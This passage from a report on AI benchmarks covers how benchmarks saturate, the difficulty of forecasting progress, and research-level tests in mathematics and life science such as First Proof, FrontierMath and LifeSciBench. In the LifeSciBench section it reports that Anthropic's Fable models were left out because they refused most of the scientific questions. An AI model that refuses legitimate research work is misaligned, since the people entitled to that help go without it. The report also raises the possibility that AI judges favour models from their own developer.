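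**Sudden jumps.** General progress was faster than the trend in autumn 2026, which accounts for roughly three of the seven months on Tier 4. The corrected problems explain some of the rest, and mathematical ability may also have improved faster than other skills. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at 169, almost 4 points above the trend line for early September, and Fable 5.2 at 174, about 6 points above the trend, or five months of ordinary progress.

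Epoch AI's projection allows for surprises of about this size. Its 90% prediction interval for mid-November 2026 runs from about 164 to 174 points, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the usual rate. Even a sponsor who knew that rate exactly could therefore be wrong by about four months either way.

A lasting change in the rate of progress causes a larger forecasting error. Before reasoning models, the index had been rising by only 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, and at the slope in the table a model needed to gain about 29 index points to reach 90%. That would have taken almost five years at the old rate, but it takes just over two at the new one, which is close to what happened. The GPQA team could not have known in 2023 which rate to use, and a sponsor today can't know whether the rate will change again.

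**Errors that lower the ceiling.** The basic formula assumes that a strong enough model will eventually score 100%. If wrong reference answers limit the score to c, the formula becomes:

score = c / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose the ceiling is 75%, the slope is 0.18 and the best model scores 60%. That model has already solved 80% of the sound questions. In less than four months, models will have solved 90% of them and will be scoring 67.5%, after which scores will barely rise. A forecaster who doesn't know about the errors would expect models to reach 90% in another 8.5 months, a score no model can legitimately achieve.

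This is probably what went wrong with the CritPt forecast, since models do much better on the corrected versions. It may not be the whole explanation, because the slope came from two OpenAI models while the forecast was for an Anthropic one, and a single index can't show that one company's models are stronger in physics than another's. Auditing a sample of questions before release would give the sponsor an estimate of c for the formula.

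A benchmark with both easy and hard questions follows a flatter curve than either group would alone. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of 140 and half 160, each with a slope of 0.3. The overall score would climb from 10% to 90% over about 29 index points, or 25 months. If every question had a difficulty of 150, the same climb would take 12.5 months.

The mixed benchmark gains the extra year but is less sensitive to progress in the middle of its range. As the best models go from 145 to 155 on the index, its score rises only from 41% to 59%, because they have solved most of the easy half and can't yet solve much of the hard half. If every question were at 150, the score would rise from 18% to 82%. A pilot run during this period would also lead the sponsor to underestimate how fast scores will rise once models begin to solve the hard half. Plotting the two halves separately would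 reveal the problem, provided the authors recorded how hard they expected each question to be.

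## What to do with a saturated benchmark

A near-perfect score is good evidence that a model can answer more questions of the same kind. On an Epoch AI podcast, Burnham says that a model that does very well on GPQA can be expected to solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems, even ones that need a specialist. GPQA was not designed to measure how much this ability helps a working scientist.

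### From exam questions to scientific work

Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, says on the same podcast that if he had known in 2020 that AI would solve questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than he saw when models were scoring 50%. He suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark. Burnham thinks people expected too much of the test, but that the huge investment in AI since then suggests the scores were a sign of something important.

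A 2026 study by Ansari and colleagues tests the link between scores and scientific work more directly. Their GPT-based agents did not fully solve any of several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made considerably less progress than similar ones had in mathematics, where they had already succeeded on open conjectures.

That is a hard test, because human physicists hadn't solved those problems either. An agent could fail it and still do much of a doctoral student's work. But the result shows that near-perfect answers to closed-ended questions don't guarantee success on problems where nobody yet knows which approach will work.

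In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The best models of that period scored between 84% and 88% on GPQA Diamond, well above the experts OpenAI had recruited.

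A trial of that size can miss a modest benefit, and today's models are much stronger, so the result may no longer hold. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack. But the trial is a clear case of models that outscored specialists on an exam giving novices no measurable help in the lab.

When a benchmark saturates, its sponsor can report that models can answer the kind of question it contains, which is useful to know. Burnham thinks even a benchmark that is saturated on release has some value, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

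### Retiring, reusing or repairing the questions

The cheapest option is to stop running the benchmark on new leading models and keep the old results public. Further runs cost money and encourage readers to find meaning in half-point gaps between scores.

A saturated benchmark may still separate weaker models. Ansari and colleagues also tested three models with public weights on the corrected version of CritPt, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5%. Kimi K3 scored 66.7%, GLM-5.3-Flash 40.3% and Qwen3.8-27B 28.2%. Qwen had no tools and the other two did, so the gap between GLM and Qwen is hard to interpret. A buyer who wants a small model to run on local hardware can still learn a lot from a test that barely separates the leading models.

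A saturated benchmark can also measure reliability. Suppose two models both average 96% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions over four attempts. The first always solves the same 190 questions and fails the other eight, while the second has a 96% chance of solving each question on each attempt. The first model gets 190 questions right all four times, and the second only about 168. A laboratory that plans to run a model unattended would care about that difference, and anyone who has saved the individual answers can calculate it without running the models again.

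*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google benchmark that tests whether models answer easy questions consistently. It has 544 prompts in families of four variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across its variants and repeated attempts. The families were built from questions that at least one model had got wrong at least once, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary easy questions.

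Repair makes sense when people still rely on the scores, or when scores have stalled and faulty questions may be the reason. It makes the measurement more accurate, but it may also show that the benchmark is nearly saturated, as it did for CritPt. It also doesn't reliably widen the gaps between the leading models. On CMT-Benchmark, where the auditors reviewed every question, GPT-5.6 Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 10.5 points before the repairs and 9.2 afterwards.

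### Harder questions or a different kind of task

A sponsor who wants to keep tracking the best models can commission harder questions in the same format. Ideas for these can come from the questions that models still miss. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. In one, the model used a wavelength of light that the question excluded. In another, it took a minus sign from a paper about a related but different calculation.

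Questions built around such slips would lower today's scores, but they would mostly test careful reading, and developers could train models to avoid the slips. Making the science harder would be better, though harder questions may not last long either. Models reached 90% on FrontierMath's hardest tier about 14 months after its release.

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, his May 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Burnham recommends changing the format instead. The old recipe had four ingredients: text-only questions, tasks that take a person a few hours at most, answers that are easy to grade, and human experts who do better than AI. Burnham advises giving up at least one of them:

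- **Text only.** Epoch AI's staff laid out the pieces of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each piece. The best models scored about 40%. People could probably finish the task in well under half an hour.
- **Short tasks.** A model could play a long run of card games, in which people improve with practice, or write a large piece of software.
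- **Easy grading.** At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Burnham suggests entering AI work for other human competitions, such as best-paper awards at scientific conferences.
- **Human superiority.** A benchmark can use problems that nobody has solved, or tasks with no top score, such as making a program run faster.

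Burnham warned that such benchmarks take more time and money, but considered all four directions far from saturated. Models have since improved quickly in some of them. The newsletter had tentatively listed the ARC-AGI puzzles among the options that go beyond text, and by September OpenAI was reporting a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6 Astra, which it ran with its own software.

Models can also saturate longer tasks early. In Adamczewski's MirrorCode, a model gets a program's documentation and a working copy, but not its source code, and has to rewrite the program. Models saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was finished. One task they could do was rewriting a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. He had specified the tasks very precisely, so a model could always check how close it was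 to finishing. Making a task longer may not make it much harder when the goal is that clear.

### Unpublished proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that are not easy to grade. They come from mathematicians' own research, and the contributors have proved the results but not published them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the project as a response to AI companies using advanced mathematics problems as benchmarks whether or not those problems matter to mathematicians.

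The first round, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers posted ten problems online with encrypted answers and gave companies and the public a week to work on them (Harvard Department of Mathematics, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*; *First Proof*, 2026). They didn't enforce any rules about how people worked on the problems or grade the results (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Companies' internal systems did far better than their public models.

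The second round, in June, formally tested four publicly available systems on ten new problems. Specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, using a journal's categories: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected (Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026)). Proofs in the first two categories counted as correct. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

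ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which used the same model but called other models when it made no progress, solved six or seven. The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline between needing minor and major revisions.

Grading was the hardest part. The referees met at Harvard for two days to do work that usually takes a journal six months or more per proof. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was that the solutions are hard to check. The systems produced many wrong proofs, and a wrong proof can look convincing for many pages.

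In the third round, published in October, thirty experts graded five systems. An incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero (*From Solvers to Research* (2026)). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the other three systems solved four, three and none. The system that solved three declined to answer five.

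Ten problems give a very rough measurement, although a score of nine, only eight months after the first round, looks close to saturation. A system with a 70% chance of solving each problem would score from five to nine in about 92% of rounds, so ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against combining the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

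Each round also takes scarce expert labour. Contributors have to hold back ten finished proofs. With two or three referees for each of about 45 submissions, the third round needed roughly 90 to 135 reviews, or three to five from each expert. The organisers have to find this labour again for each new set of models they want to test.

### Problems nobody has solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Grading is still automatic, because each problem has a program, or verifier, that checks proposed solutions. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of 1s and −1s, with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI added the problem, but a computer can easily check a candidate.

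Epoch AI expanded FrontierMath: Open Problems to 50 problems in July 2026. It runs each model four times on each problem. A solution counts towards the headline score only after a verifier accepts it and a mathematician confirms it (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026)).

Mathematicians also have to judge whether the problems matter. The first problem AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but couldn't prove. Brian had rated it moderately interesting and planned to publish the solution, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, told Epoch AI that tastes vary so much that every mathematician will probably wonder why some of the problems were included.

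The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* page records other difficulties. Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions, and a third because the counterexample it required might be too large to check. In August, a team used AI to solve a problem about the symmetry group M23, and one member said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution, then in September added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

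*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) needs no custom verifiers because it requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, all of which had been open in August. OpenAI published many of the solutions in a release of more than 700 proofs. The score of 3% was therefore a poor guide to what a developer could do with its own methods and budget. Later models may train on the published proofs, so a quarter of the benchmark became unreliable for testing them within about three months. Epoch AI can leave those conjectures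 out of future comparisons, but the remaining set will be smaller and probably harder.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to physics, with 46 unsolved problems in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Solutions to such problems are often written arguments that no simple program can check, so four AI models judge each one. GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of the problems when averaged across the judges, but their counts differed. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 15 of Astra's solutions, Kimi K3 accepted 13, and the other two accepted nine each.

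The judges may favour related models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, gave Astra its highest score. It credited Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max with solving only 1% to 4% of the problems, while the other three judges credited them with 6% to 9%. GPT-5.6 Sol may instead be better at spotting errors, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

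All four judges accepted GPT-6 Astra's solution to one physics problem about the accuracy of a classic estimate of the disorder left in ice at low temperatures. If specialists confirm that the solution is correct, the failure of Ansari and colleagues' agents will already look dated. Specialists would need to read only the solutions that at least one judge accepted, which is far less work than reviewing every submission.

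On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners raised a broader objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous ones as a benchmark. They see a solution as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

This objection would hold even if the benchmarks measured ability perfectly. It applies most clearly to OpenProblemBench, which includes Goldbach's conjecture, a problem about sums of prime numbers that has been open since 1742. First Proof largely avoids the objection because its contributors have already proved their results. Its third round also graded exposition and the crediting of earlier work. The objection is weaker in applied science, where a better catalyst is useful even before anyone understands why it works.

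### Tasks graded with rubrics

Checking the answer to an open question in experimental science may take months in a laboratory. Several newer benchmarks therefore use realistic tasks and grade responses against experts' lists of criteria, as FrontierScience does for its research tasks. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests that scientists send to AI agents, describes this as giving up a clean answer key to get closer to real work.

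The largest is LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026. Its 750 tasks come from 173 scientists with PhDs and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry (Liu, Ho and colleagues, *LifeSciBench*). More than half of the tasks include files such as images, spreadsheets or gene sequences. Experts reviewed each task in at least two rounds. Another 453 reviewers then judged whether the tasks were realistic and scientifically sound, and more than 96% agreed on every point.

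One published task gives the model data on gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. The model has to sort the measured spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend "the 1–2 most promising targeted therapies" for the patient. The rubric has 76 points, 30 of them for the cell types and the rest for identifying possible drug targets, choosing treatments and noting a limitation. A response needs 70% of the total to pass.

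This rubric requires more than the prompt does. A response that gets all the cell types right, recommends one of the two preferred therapies and explains the limitation, but doesn't discuss any other targets, meets the prompt's requirements. It still earns only 47 points, or 62%, and fails. The rubric also awards points for details about a target that isn't among the preferred recommendations. The reviewers were supposed to remove requirements that weren't in the prompt, and this example suggests that some remain.

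OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-science model, did best, passing 36.1% of the tasks. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or web links, which supports Burnham's advice to go beyond text.

OpenAI later reported 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying whether these were pass rates or average rubric scores. GPT-Rosalind's average rubric score was 57.6%, so the new figures could mean a large advance or almost none. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Fable models because they refused most of the questions. It also says high scores wouldn't prove a model speeds up research, since each task allows only one response and real projects involve repeated experiments and changes of plan.

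A model applies LifeSciBench's rubrics because human grading would be expensive. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria. At one minute each, a person would need 317 hours to grade one model's responses, which would cost about $32,000 at GPQA's hourly rate. OpenAI had experts grade a sample to check the automatic grader.

Other teams have tried to save experts' time by starting from work that scientists have already done. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) takes its 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published laboratory protocols. Those changes also helped determine what a good answer should contain, though several scientists still had to review each task. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), only 98 of 647 candidate tasks based on real research (15%) passed every check, while GPQA Diamond kept about a third of its candidates.

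### Whether the next benchmark is worth its cost

On Epoch AI's podcast, the host put the critics' case to Burnham and Adamczewski. Critics argue that sponsors now spend millions of dollars on benchmarks that models may saturate within months, or a year or two for very good ones. In their view, a test that takes six months to build may be out of date when it is finished.

Adamczewski agrees that benchmark costs will keep rising as AI takes on more impressive tasks, but he expects the results to become more valuable too, because knowing what a system can and can't do matters more when the system is powerful. If every other benchmark had saturated, the one team with a working test would have something very valuable. Burnham suggests judging the cost as a share of AI companies' revenue.

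They think sponsors can also shorten the work by having more people write tasks at the same time and by using AI. Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles his own speed, though he doesn't trust the estimate. AI helps less with choosing problems, and Burnham hasn't been impressed by its suggestions for unsolved problems that are both interesting and checkable.

The cost also depends on how much work experts have to do each time a new model comes out:

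| Benchmark | Experts' work before testing | Experts' work for each new model |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Supply ten unpublished proofs for each round | Two or three referees read every submission |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Find the problems and write the verifiers | A mathematician confirms each accepted solution |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Choose the problems and check the Lean statements | None, because a computer checks the proofs |
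| OpenProblemBench | Check that the problems are open and clearly stated | None at present, though accepted solutions need confirming |
| LifeSciBench | Write and review 750 tasks and rubrics | None, apart from checking the grader |

The critics are right that expert-written benchmarks now cost much more for each month they stay useful. GPQA cost about $120,000, and its Diamond subset separated leading models for about two years, which works out to $5,000 a month. A $3 million benchmark that lasted a year would cost $250,000 a month, 50 times as much. That $3 million is 0.03% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but most university groups can't afford it.

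The greater danger may therefore be that only AI developers can afford to test AI. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath, built LifeSciBench and is so far the only one to have bought access to the verifiers for Open Problems. Epoch AI owns Open Problems and developed it independently, with support from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. More funding of that kind would address the critics' concerns better than cheaper questions would.

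Whether a benchmark is worth the money depends on the decision it will inform. A test that lasts six months may be worth buying for a regulator or safety team deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, provided the next test is ready in time. A laboratory choosing between two leading models would do better to spend a week trying both on its own work.
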